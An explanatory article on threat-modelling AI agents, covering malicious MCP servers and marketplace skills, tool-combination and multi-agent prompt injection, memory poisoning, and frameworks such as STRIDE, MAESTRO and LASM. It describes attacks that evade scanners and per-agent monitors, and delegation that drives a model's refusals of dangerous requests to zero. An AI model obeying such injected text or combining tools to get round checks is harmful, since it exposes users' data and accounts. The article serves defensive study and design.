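Each token carried all of the customer's rights, including access to every project the customer could open. Mittwald noticed the attack on 4 November and counted 56 compromised projects. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that a second attack in the night before 12 November led the company to switch off its customer portal again. Nothing in the published account suggests that the attacker had to trick a language model. Tokens limited to one project or to read-only access would have reduced the damage whatever the flaw was.

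Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, had an MCP server in its development environment that required no login and had administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports that compromised machine identities later gave access to parts of the production system, and that the attacker queried a production database. A threat model that covered only the production system could easily have left out the development server.

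Trend Micro counted 492 MCP servers on the internet without client authentication or encryption. It later reported in *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* that the number of exposed servers had almost tripled within a few months.

### Malicious tools and updates

Careful permissions offer less protection if the tool itself is malicious. In September 2025, the security company Koi found what The Hacker News (2025) described as the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the service Postmark. Koi reports that 15 versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to an outside address. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package.

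When the agent used the tool to send an email, the tool reported success, so the agent had no sign of a problem. The developer deleted the package from npm, the public registry that distributed it, but this didn't remove copies already installed.

The Postmark-MCP package contained a backdoor, but the number of victims is very uncertain. Koi estimated that the package exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day at about 300 organisations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that 20% were in active use. Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* reports 1,643 downloads in total, so nearly all of them would have to fall in one week to match Koi's weekly figure.

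In a case from late 2026, the attack came even earlier, before the agent's first tool call. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found two MCP servers posing as tools for cryptocurrency traders. An MCP server that a coding agent starts on the user's computer normally has the user's own permissions. These two launched malware as soon as they started, so a request to approve the first tool call would have come too late. One part of the malware replaced cryptocurrency addresses that the user copied, and the attackers' addresses received about $49,900.

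The same operation manipulated GitHub's search results. One of its repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on its repositories, 1,222 looked fake, so a repository's popularity was weak evidence that it was safe.

OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, has had similar trouble with skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes code. One early investigation found 341 malicious skills, and ClawHub added two automatic scanners in response. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that got past the scanners between February and May 2026. One contained 22 MB of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to read.

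Another of the five was presented as a financial adviser. Its instructions were for the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the products after installation. A scanner that looks for stolen passwords or known malware may not detect biased advice.

Developers can "pin" a tool to one version to avoid unexpected updates, but the tool may still download new versions of the packages it depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned servers did this in tests by the security company Corelight. Old versions are also risky. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in those servers.

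The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 MCP servers listed on marketplaces and found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some listings pointed to expired domains, which a stranger might be able to register and use to run a server that agents already trust.

### Harmless tools in combination

A tool that passes every check on its own can still be dangerous when an agent can combine it with another. For example, an agent with one tool that reads private files and another that sends email can read a file into its context and then email the contents, though neither tool could leak the file alone. The model passes the data from one tool to the other, so reviewing either tool's code would not reveal the risk.

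*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) tested attacks that combined tools from a set of 32, each of which did something ordinary. Scanners that examined the tools one at a time found nothing malicious, but the attacks succeeded 73% of the time with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with the newer, more capable Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An attack can also pass from one skill to another through a saved file. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), such attacks succeeded in 60% to 76% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the type of attack.

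Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for such combinations. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check. The third element of Willison's "lethal trifecta" covers only sending data out. Meta's rule extends it to actions like deleting a file or making a payment.

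Meta uses an email assistant as its main example. With all three properties, a spam email could make it forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The developer can remove any one of them:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from trusted senders |
| Private data | It works in a test environment, without the real inbox |
| Outside communication | It emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

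Each of these options has drawbacks. An assistant without access to the real inbox is of little use for managing email, and trusted senders sometimes forward text from strangers. Checking drafts is probably the most practical option for many users, but it takes time, and Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without thinking.

An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any injection from the web would still be in the context, but the agent could not send the data out.

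The booking assistant in the OpenClaw case has all three properties and by default runs shell commands without asking, so it fails the test.

Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less severe results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. It supplements least privilege but does not replace it. The original diagram was less careful and, according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labelled every combination of two properties "Safe".

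Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because the context is empty, but an agent with long-term memory may retrieve text that came from a stranger in an earlier session. A developer who counts only the current session's inputs could conclude that the agent has two properties when it has three.

### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, with an orchestrator agent that assigns the work and combines the results. Each agent's answer becomes part of another agent's context, so an injection that reaches one agent can spread to others. A filter on the system's external inputs and outputs doesn't check these internal messages.

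Agents that belong to different people may also work together. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, treats messages from other agents as a route of attack, alongside files, database rows and tool results. It counts an attack as successful only if the attack causes harm, since an agent may read a hostile message and ignore it.

Delegation can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 15.4% of openly dangerous requests when it worked alone. When one agent planned the work and passed the steps to another, refusals fell to zero.

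*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured how injections affect a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs the other five agents, which handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and final output. The attacker controls some of the content the system reads, but none of the agents.

The researchers listed 14 attack vectors and tried 50 attack texts for each. An attempt counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. At first, the agents' only protection was the instructions in their prompts.

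| Where the attack enters | Vectors | Success at first | Success with four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| **Overall** | **14** | **31.2%** | **4.2%** |

Poisoned documents were the most successful single attack vector, with a success rate of 48%, compared with 42% for poisoned tool descriptions. Attacks on the orchestrator succeeded less often but could affect the whole system, for example by sending sensitive work to an agent that lacked the right checks.

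Paul and Nandy also tested each of the four defences separately:

- **Signed messages.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of where its content came from. Success through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%.
- **Checks at every agent.** Software checks the format and length of each message and looks for instructions in it. Success through tool outputs fell from 43% to 9.5%.
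- **Tools limited by role.** The retrieval agent can't run code, for example, and the code agent can't open the compliance database. This blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.
- **Monitoring of message patterns.** A separate monitor flags unexpected recipients or unusual amounts of traffic. Success against the orchestrator fell from 28% to 4.5%.

These figures come from one system that Paul and Nandy set up with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each vector, they report the highest rate among the three models, which pushes the results up. With fifty attempts, a rate of 48% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the ranking of the vectors is uncertain. A company with newer models and a different arrangement of agents can't assume that the 43% figure applies to it.

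The 4.2% figure also doesn't match the category results, since weighting the four categories by their number of vectors gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attack texts, which they had refined to get past the instructions in the prompts, but not to get past the four defences. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may do better, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

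The result for signed messages is hard to explain, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can still sign its own output. The record of origins might help if the receiving agent distrusts anything that came from outside, but then the benefit comes from that rule rather than the signature.

The case for limiting tools by role depends much less on these percentages, because ordinary code enforces the limit even if an attacker fully controls an agent. But an agent can still misuse the tools its role requires. When this was the only defence, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 34% of the time.

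## Applying STRIDE to an AI agent

Most published attempts to apply STRIDE to AI agents start with a list of known threats and sort them into the six categories. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) did this for nine threats in their Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA). They took the threats from published research and their own analysis, and seven security and AI specialists reviewed the list. Narajala and Narayan did not test the attacks on live systems, so ATFAA describes plausible threats but does not show how often the attacks would succeed.

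### An agent threat for each category

The table gives one example per category, five of them from ATFAA. The information disclosure example comes from *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 57 threats to systems that use MCP.

| Category | Property violated | Agent threat | Component affected |
|---|---|---|---|
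| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker uses a stolen key to pose as a trusted agent | Identity checks |
| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker plants false information that affects later decisions | Long-term memory or retrieval store |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An attacker spreads an attack over several agents, so nobody can tell who was responsible | Logs |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Text from one user's conversation leaks into another's | Context of a shared model |
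| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker's input sets off very long reasoning or huge searches | Model and computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An attacker makes the agent combine permitted tools to get a forbidden result | Tools |

Some of these threats resemble those in ordinary software, but agents add variations. For tampering, Narajala and Narayan give the example of a false exception to a security rule in an agent's knowledge base. The agent wrongly classifies unauthorised access as acceptable and logs that judgement. Later it reads its own log as evidence, which reinforces the error.

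Denial of service can also affect people. In another ATFAA threat, an attacker produces so many trivial alerts that human reviewers miss the one that matters.

Repudiation matters more for agents than its low profile suggests. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which applies STRIDE to agents' identities, describes an owner who denies responsibility for what an agent did. If the booking assistant's log records only that the developer's account sent an email, no one can tell from the log whether the developer asked for the email, the model made a mistake or text written by a stranger caused it.

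One of ATFAA's spoofing threats fits that category less well. An attacker makes an agent sound certain or cite a false authority so that the user follows harmful advice. The user knows which agent gave the advice, so better authentication wouldn't help. In the MCP list, Huang and colleagues class blind trust in a model's output as tampering, which isn't obviously a better fit.

ATFAA is weakest on information disclosure. The category appears only once, as a second label for memory poisoning, and the description of that threat covers false information going in rather than private data coming out. Narajala and Narayan also give an example of data theft in which an attacker combines a permitted search with a badly isolated tool for running code, but they classify it by its method, as elevation of privilege, rather than by its result. An analyst who looked for leaks using only their summary table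 would find very little, even though EchoLeak and many other attacks on agents aim to steal data.

The MCP list has the opposite balance. It contains 16 threats of information disclosure and 22 of tampering, but only one of repudiation (weak or missing logs). Most of the threats come from existing lists, so the repudiation count may be low only because people write less about logs.

Sorting known threats is also easier than finding threats in a diagram, as Microsoft's engineers did with STRIDE. Fitting a list of attacks into the six categories doesn't show that the categories would have helped anyone find those attacks.

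### Where injected text belongs

Published mappings put prompt injection in different STRIDE categories. Huang and colleagues class it as tampering. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) treat it as a way to elevate privileges. The security company Sophos wrote an article on the subject while OWASP was still drafting its first list of risks for language models. A table in that article puts prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, and the text also mentions information disclosure.

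Each label makes sense for a different part of the system. In an earlier example, a marketing email made an assistant hide a message about a contract deadline:

- **The context.** The attacker's text changes the task that the model carries out, which looks like tampering. But nobody altered the email on its way, so a check that it arrived intact would pass.
- **The source of the instruction.** The model treats a stranger's words as the user's, which looks like spoofing. But the email may carry the attacker's real address, so verifying the sender wouldn't necessarily help.
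- **The action.** The attacker gets the email tool to mark a message as read, which the attacker has no right to do. This looks like elevation of privilege.

Hernan and colleagues advised readers not to worry much about labels. That is sensible if the team understands the attack, but each category suggests a different defence. A team that labelled the email "tampering" and added an integrity check would not have stopped this attack.

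*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, assigns some threats to several STRIDE categories instead of choosing one. It lists user impersonation under four, because the impersonator may go on to read private data, influence the model or use up the service's resources.

Inconsistent labels also make totals unreliable. The MCP list classifies a malicious tool whose name resembles a legitimate one as tampering, but classifies a malicious tool that masquerades as a legitimate one as spoofing. It also classifies remote code execution as tampering, although Microsoft's chart uses a remote user running commands as its example of elevation of privilege.

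The component an analyst assigns a threat to may matter more than the STRIDE category. Huang and colleagues list tool poisoning under the tools, and closely related attacks under the model and the MCP server. But the application that connects to the server is a good place to stop such an attack, because it receives every tool description before the model does. Five of the seven applications they tested did not check the descriptions. An analyst who assigned the threat to the tool and looked for defences only there would not notice that these checks were missing.

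### Valid permissions, several roles and honest mistakes

In the email example, the agent had permission to mark messages as read. Whether the attack counts as elevation of privilege depends on whose privileges the analyst considers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* defines the category as an agent exceeding its delegated authority, for instance by spending more than its budget or acting after its time has run out. The attack doesn't meet that definition, because the agent stayed within its authority. It does count if the analyst considers the attacker's privileges, because the attacker gained an ability that nobody had granted them.

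Huang and colleagues classify the confused deputy as elevation of privilege, which seems the more useful reading. An analyst should therefore ask what each outside party could achieve through the agent, as well as what the agent is allowed to do.

An agent doesn't fit neatly into one type of element on a data flow diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security company Bishop Fox, describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. The same agent may be a trusted insider for one system and a potentially malicious outsider for another.

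Microsoft's STRIDE chart lists all six threats for a process, so an analyst who draws an agent as a process won't skip a category. The danger is that the analyst may put the trust boundary in the wrong place. If they draw the agent inside the boundary because the company owns it, everything the agent sends to other internal systems will look trustworthy, including requests that an attacker's text caused the agent to make.

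Some harmful actions involve no attacker. Bishop Fox gives the example of an agent that books business travel and receives a request for the cheapest flights between San Francisco and San Jose on certain dates in January. The agent might pick the wrong cities, book for the wrong employee or choose the right dates in a later year because the tickets cost less. An employee might also write a date in a format that the agent reads differently.

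All nine ATFAA threats involve an attacker, so none of them covers an accident such as a wrong booking. Huang and colleagues include a few accidents, such as irregular requests from an unstable model, and classify them as denial of service. That category fits accidents that stop something from working, but a wrong booking leaves the system running normally.

The properties behind STRIDE apply more broadly than its threats. A wrong booking is a loss of integrity even if nobody tampered with anything, so an analyst could also ask how each property might fail by accident. Bishop Fox suggests protections such as a fixed spending limit per flight and a rule that the agent must ask for an employee number or a year when a request is ambiguous. The spending limit works against both mistakes and attacks. Microsoft also includes both ordinary failures and deliberate attacks in threat modelling for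 AI.

### The case for keeping STRIDE

Bishop Fox argues that AI invalidates the assumption of fixed roles, but that STRIDE still works. The first version of Bishop Fox's travel agent only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox goes through all six STRIDE categories for this version and finds that replacing the AI with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats.

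That is a weak test because this version is barely an agent. It makes no decisions of its own and contacts no outside service. For a version that deals with airlines and company approvals, Bishop Fox adds MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI system into layers. Bishop Fox also writes that STRIDE "breaks down" for agentic AI, which is hard to reconcile with the article's opening claim.

In the larger example, the AI travel agent can write to the approvals database, so someone could manipulate it into approving a trip or changing the conditions for approval. STRIDE identifies this as tampering, as long as the analyst doesn't assume the agent will behave as intended. Bishop Fox notes that some organisations start by treating their own agents as insider threats. STRIDE's existing questions work quite well once the diagram treats the agent this way.

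Other practitioners also think the method needs to be used better more than it needs to be replaced. The Security Table podcast episode *Don't Bury the Model T* rejects the idea that unpredictable AI systems need an entirely new approach. Shostack + Friends' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* recommends first establishing whether a company trains a model, operates one or calls someone else's, and what it uses the model for. The answers change how STRIDE applies. For example, the booking developer calls Anthropic's model, so information disclosure should be considered for every call that sends the context out.

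The most substantial evidence on this side comes from OpenClaw's own code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, drew a data flow diagram of the software around the model. They concentrated on three trust boundaries: where user input enters, where the agent's core passes work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts the network. At each boundary they asked three questions:

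- What data under an attacker's control crosses it?
- What privileged operation follows?
- Which component handles the step between the two?

They then adapted STRIDE to what a review of source code can find. They dropped denial of service because it usually shows up only when a program runs, and repudiation because it concerns logs. They split tampering in two, because untrusted text entering a prompt requires a different check from untrusted data reaching a shell command. They wrote rules covering the resulting five categories for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan code for flaws.

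The rules are based on 229 OpenClaw security advisories published before April 2026 and were tested on 217 later ones. Semgrep's standard rules detected 21.7% of the later flaws, and adding the new rules raised this to 66.8%. For CodeQL, the figure rose from 13.8% to 75.1%.

These gains come with many false alarms. A flaw counted as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the repair later changed, which favours rules that flag a lot of code. Zhang and colleagues ran the scanners on the current version of OpenClaw and found that only six of the 50 warnings they checked by hand were real problems.

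The results are also limited evidence that STRIDE itself helped, because the rules came from real advisories as well as the STRIDE categories, and the researchers did not compare them with rules written from the same advisories alone. The study leaves out failures that depend on the model's judgement. It is good evidence that agents contain many conventional software flaws, which one would expect a conventional method to find.

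### A seventh letter

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an A to STRIDE for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", a category that covers prompt injection, poisoned context or memory, unsafe tool use and manipulation of the model's reasoning.

The best argument for the extra letter is that a checklist should remind people of things they would otherwise forget. An engineer who has never heard of prompt injection might go through all six original categories without thinking of it. The disagreement over which category it belongs to makes this more likely, because the engineer wouldn't know where to look.

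Each of the original six STRIDE categories corresponds to a security property, but A, the category added for agent-specific attacks, does not. It groups attacks by the kind of system they affect. If instructions injected through an email cause an agent to leak customer records, the attack belongs under both A and information disclosure, but classifying it under A doesn't help the engineer identify what to protect. A may work better as a reminder to look for certain attacks than as a separate category.

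ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Three vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, each examine a diagram of an agent and list possible threats. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, combines their answers into one threat model.

Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned the diagram-reading models, training existing models further on specialised examples. They used about 1,200 computer-generated records, each with a diagram and notes on its threats and defences. They trained on two thirds of the records and split the rest equally between validation (checking progress during training) and testing. Training took about 27 minutes.

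The published results are mostly examples. Before the extra training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use, and suggested defences for them. A second model went from finding one threat to finding several.

Bandara and colleagues report no accuracy score for the test records. They do show the models' loss, a measure of error, which was consistently higher on the validation records than on the training records, sometimes about three times as high. They acknowledge that this suggests overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification" therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

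The examples also can't show whether STRIDE needs the added A category. The training records already contained agent-specific threats, so the models learned to produce those labels. A useful test would be to give two groups the same diagrams, have one group use the original six categories and the other use all seven, and count the real threats each group found.

### New meanings for the six letters

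Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep STRIDE's six categories but redefine most of them. Spoofing means impersonating a model, for example through a fake service that offers free access and records users' prompts. Tampering means poisoning data or models, and repudiation means losing the records that connect an output to its source. Information disclosure means recovering training data through repeated queries. Denial of service stays close to its original meaning. Elevation of privilege means getting around a model's safety training.

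These definitions suit a company that trains or hosts a model. They are less helpful to the booking developer, who can't inspect Claude's training data but has to worry about the shell, the database and the memory files. A developer who reads them narrowly could miss a familiar problem, such as an MCP server with administrator rights it doesn't need.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their approach on one chatbot in a sandbox. The chatbot used Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, to answer questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five types and ran each three times. An attack succeeded if the model left its assigned role, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the answers.

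They then removed formatting code from retrieved documents and placed retrieved text between markers that identified it as a customer's email. The overall attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The rate fell from 75% to 10% for injections through retrieved documents, and from 90% to 20% for attacks split across several fragments of text.

The drop is large enough to suggest that the changes helped protect this chatbot against these prompts, but the test doesn't show which of the two changes was responsible. The success rate of direct attempts to get around the model's rules also fell, from 70% to 10%, and it isn't clear why changes to retrieved text would have that effect.

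Some of the figures must also be rounded. Each type of attack had 30 runs, and 75% of 30 is 22.5.

The attackers also didn't adapt to the new defences. A similar defence based on markers performed poorly when Nasr and colleagues let the attack adapt. The test measured only the chatbot's answers, so it provides little information about an agent that can act through tools.

The test is even weaker evidence for the revised categories. Choosing the same markers without STRIDE-AI would have produced the same results. All five types of prompt tried to make the model disobey its instructions, so the test didn't cover a fake model service, poisoned training data, missing logs, the recovery of training data or an overload.

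Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say their method correctly predicted that indirect prompt injection was a critical risk. That risk was already well known, and they cite Greshake and colleagues' 2023 paper on it. They acknowledge that relying on one case study is a major limitation. They plan a study with several assessors, which could show whether different people reach the same ratings.

### Attacks that pass every component check

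In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), security consultant Christian Schneider is concerned more with the habit of applying STRIDE's categories to one component at a time than with the categories themselves. He imagines a review of a company's assistant in which the mailbox has access controls, the retrieval system filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and each tool checks permissions. Every component passes, but an attack like EchoLeak would still work because it uses each of them as intended.

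He identifies three things such a review tends to miss. An attacker's text can stay in the system and influence later decisions. A small effect in one component can cause a larger one in the next. A series of legitimate actions can add up to a harmful result.

His example with several agents shows how hard this can be to notice. A customer's request contains hidden instructions for the agent that sorts incoming messages. That agent passes them to a second agent, which looks up information, and the second passes them to a third, which can change accounts. The third agent makes an unauthorised change because the request came from a trusted agent, and the supervising agent logs it as normal. Each agent did its job, so a monitor that checked them separately would detect nothing wrong.

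*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a separate paper with the same title as Narajala and Narayan's, studies a network-monitoring agent. It makes the related criticism that STRIDE treats a system's structure as fixed, while an agent's behaviour changes as its memory and surroundings change.

A defender of STRIDE could reply that Schneider's imaginary review is incomplete because it leaves out the answer on the user's screen, through which data leaked in EchoLeak. If the diagram had included that flow, a reviewer using Microsoft's chart would have had to ask what could leak through it.

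This reply is only partly convincing. The reviewer would know that data could leave through the answer, but would still have to trace the whole path to notice that a stranger's email could control what the answer contained. This weakness is older than AI agents, as Hernan and colleagues' warning about combined parts shows, but an agent that chooses its own steps creates many more combinations.

Schneider recommends keeping STRIDE and adding scenarios to it. He says STRIDE would catch an attack like EchoLeak if the reviewer applied it to the whole path. For each scenario, the team picks a place where an attacker could introduce text, such as a PDF that the agent will summarise, and follows that text through the agent's inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents. At each stage, the team asks what could go wrong, which protection would stop it and what would happen if that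 protection failed. The team then turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees.

His evidence is his experience of reviewing such systems, which he does for a living, and he doesn't report how many threats scenarios found that STRIDE had missed. Scenarios also have the problem that led Microsoft to adopt a chart, since a team can only follow the attacks it thinks of. A team that uses both can go through the chart to find weak points nobody had thought about, then use scenarios to see which of them an attacker could connect.

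## Dividing an agent system into layers

Layered models organise the search for attacks that use several components, like the one on Schneider's hypothetical assistant. The analyst assigns each component to a layer, reviews the known threats to that layer, and then looks for attacks that start in one layer and do damage in another. Threat models for connected devices already took this approach, with device, network and application layers. Two recent models for AI agents have seven layers each, partly because the language model, the stored data and the software that runs the tools fail in different ways and often belong to different companies.

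### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Bishop Fox added MAESTRO to STRIDE when it analysed its larger travel agent. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome.

Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but finds that it leaves out attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data. It also leaves out harm that arises when agents interact, for example when several trading agents secretly coordinate to manipulate prices. Huang finds similar gaps in five other established methods.

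The table gives one threat from each layer. The last column shows where the parts of the booking assistant would probably go.

| Layer | What it covers | One of its threats | Booking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model itself | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | Claude |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores, retrieval | An attacker alters stored data, so the agent acts on false information | Production database, memory files |
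| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | An attacker compromises a library that the framework uses | OpenClaw |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Cloud services and machines | An attacker moves from one machine to others | The developer's workstation |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs, monitoring | Logs expose sensitive data | Session transcripts |
| 6. Security and compliance | Protective measures in all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI agent that looks for intruders | List of allowed senders, sandbox |
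| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications, marketplaces, other agents | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a public registry | Telegram, email, customers |

The analysis has six steps:

1. Divide the system into the seven layers, and describe what each agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with.
2. Go through the threats listed for each layer and adapt them to the system.
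3. Look for threats that cross layers.
4. Rate the likelihood and impact of each threat, and rank the threats.
5. Plan defences for the most important ones.
6. Put the defences in place, keep monitoring, and update the threat model when the system changes.

For the third step, Huang gives the example of an attacker who exploits a flaw in the infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and the model learns from that data at its next update (layer 1). Someone who reviewed only the model might find the bad data without finding the flaw that let it in. The booking assistant isn't exposed to the last part of this attack, because the developer doesn't train Claude.

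The seven lists contain 50 threats, but their coverage is uneven. Prompt injection does not appear by name in any of them, although most of the attacks on agents described so far depend on it. Huang mentions it only in a later passage about conversational agents. An analyst working through the layers would have to recognise it under a broader heading, such as the manipulation of an agent's goals. All seven threats in the security layer concern AI agents that do security work, so a company that relies on ordinary access rules and firewalls would find little there.

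The fourth step refers to a risk matrix but doesn't specify its scales, so each team has to choose its own.

### A network monitor under attack

In *Securing Agentic AI* (August 2025), three researchers at Texas Tech University applied MAESTRO to a working agent. The agent watches a computer network for attacks, explains what it finds and adjusts some of its own settings, such as how long to record traffic when something looks wrong. It bases the recording time on a history file of earlier attacks, which serves as its memory.

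The researchers assigned the agent's parts to the seven layers and listed ten threats. They rated each threat from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on three scales and multiplied the ratings:

R = P × I × E

Here P is the likelihood of the attack, I is its impact and E is its exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could carry it out.

| Threat | P | I | E | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
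| Manipulation of the model's step-by-step reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Exploitation of the agent's planning | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Exploitation of several agents | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Manipulation through inputs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful actions on critical systems | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Supply chain compromise | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
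| Knowledge base poisoning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

They then tested two of the ten. To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic five times at 10,000 packets per second. The agent's dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds, but during the attack the gap between updates grew to more than 13 seconds. Elsewhere, the paper gives the increase as about 13-fold, but the entries in the agent's log are roughly 12 seconds apart, which fits the smaller increase much better.

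The knowledge base poisoning experiment added 20 false entries about severe attacks to the history file. With genuine entries, the agent chose a reasonable recording time, such as 34 seconds. With the false ones, it acted as if the network were under serious threat and recorded for much longer. The recordings became so large that analysing them slowed attack detection and used a lot of memory and processing power.

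The second test shows why analysts look across layers. The false entries went into the data layer, changed a decision in the agent framework and strained the infrastructure. An analyst who thought of poisoned data only as a cause of wrong answers would not have expected the agent to slow down. However, the researchers edited the history file by hand, so the test does not show how an attacker would get access to it.

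The test also casts doubt on the risk scores. Knowledge base poisoning shares the lowest score, 9, because the researchers rated its exploitability as low, yet they describe the successful test as a low-effort attack. A medium rating would double the score to 18, and a high one would raise it to 27, the same as resource exhaustion. Each score is the product of three ratings from 1 to 3, so only ten different scores are possible, and changing one rating by one step can reorder much of the list.

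The layer assignments aren't consistent either. Four of the ten threats have a different main layer in the paper's risk matrix than in its initial mapping. For instance, memory and context manipulation moves from the foundation model to the agent framework, and supply chain compromise moves from security and compliance to data operations. Three people who had studied the same agent for months couldn't settle on a layer for these threats, so a team that divides its work by layer could easily leave a threat with nobody responsible for it.

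The tests in *Securing Agentic AI* confirm that the two attacks work. The paper concludes that they also confirm MAESTRO's value in practice, but one attack is denial of service and the other is tampering with a data store, and analysts who follow Microsoft's STRIDE chart would check for both. To show that the layers helped, the researchers would have had to compare their list of threats with one that somebody else had made for the same agent using STRIDE.

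### Layers based on what each part trusts

In an April 2026 survey, Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security using a different set of seven layers, the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM). Each layer has its own trust boundary.

| Layer | What the agent trusts | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The model's training | A backdoor in the model |
| 2. Cognitive | Its own reasoning | A false premise that changes the plan |
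| 3. Memory | What it retrieves | Memory poisoning |
| 4. Tool execution | What tools return | Indirect prompt injection |
| 5. Multi-agent coordination | Messages from other agents | A hijacked agent that passes on malicious instructions |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | A malicious MCP server |
| 7. Governance | Its logs | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause |

Chu puts two kinds of attack in separate layers only if monitoring for one does not detect the other and defences against one do not work against the other. This is why the first two layers are separate even though both involve the same model. Retraining can make a model refuse more requests, but it provides no check on whether the current plan rests on a false premise.

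LASM places several threats in different layers than MAESTRO does. It gives memory its own layer instead of grouping it with databases. Indirect prompt injection belongs to the tool execution layer, because the agent usually reads the attacker's text in a tool's output. A poisoned MCP tool description belongs to the ecosystem layer, because it arrives with an installed tool. Attacks between agents have their own layer, whereas MAESTRO groups them with users and marketplaces. Unlike MAESTRO, LASM has no separate layers for infrastructure and monitoring.

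The best argument for LASM is that attacks with the same label can need defences in different places. Three attacks that Chu examines all come under "prompt injection" in OWASP's older list of risks for language models. One plants documents in a retrieval store, another spreads from agent to agent, and the third adds a computer-generated string of characters to a prompt. Chu assigns them to the memory, coordination and foundation layers, respectively. A company that bought one product against "prompt injection" would probably not be protected from all three.

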